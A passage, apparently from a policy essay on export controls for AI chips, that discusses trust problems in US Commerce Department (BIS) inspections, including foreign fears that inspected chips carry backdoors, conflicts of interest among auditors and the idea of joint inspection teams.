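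The owner would also get back a chip that had spent time in an American government office. A foreign ministry that feared a backdoor would have good reason to test the chip before using it again, or to insist that its own experts be present while the office had it.

Ordinary inspections raise the same question of trust. BIS has too few staff to carry them all out, and the United States has no system for accrediting private auditors. Auditors chosen and paid by exporters would have a reason to overlook problems, while importing countries might see auditors chosen by BIS as American agents. Joint teams from the US and importing governments would be slower and more expensive, but each side could watch the other count the chips.
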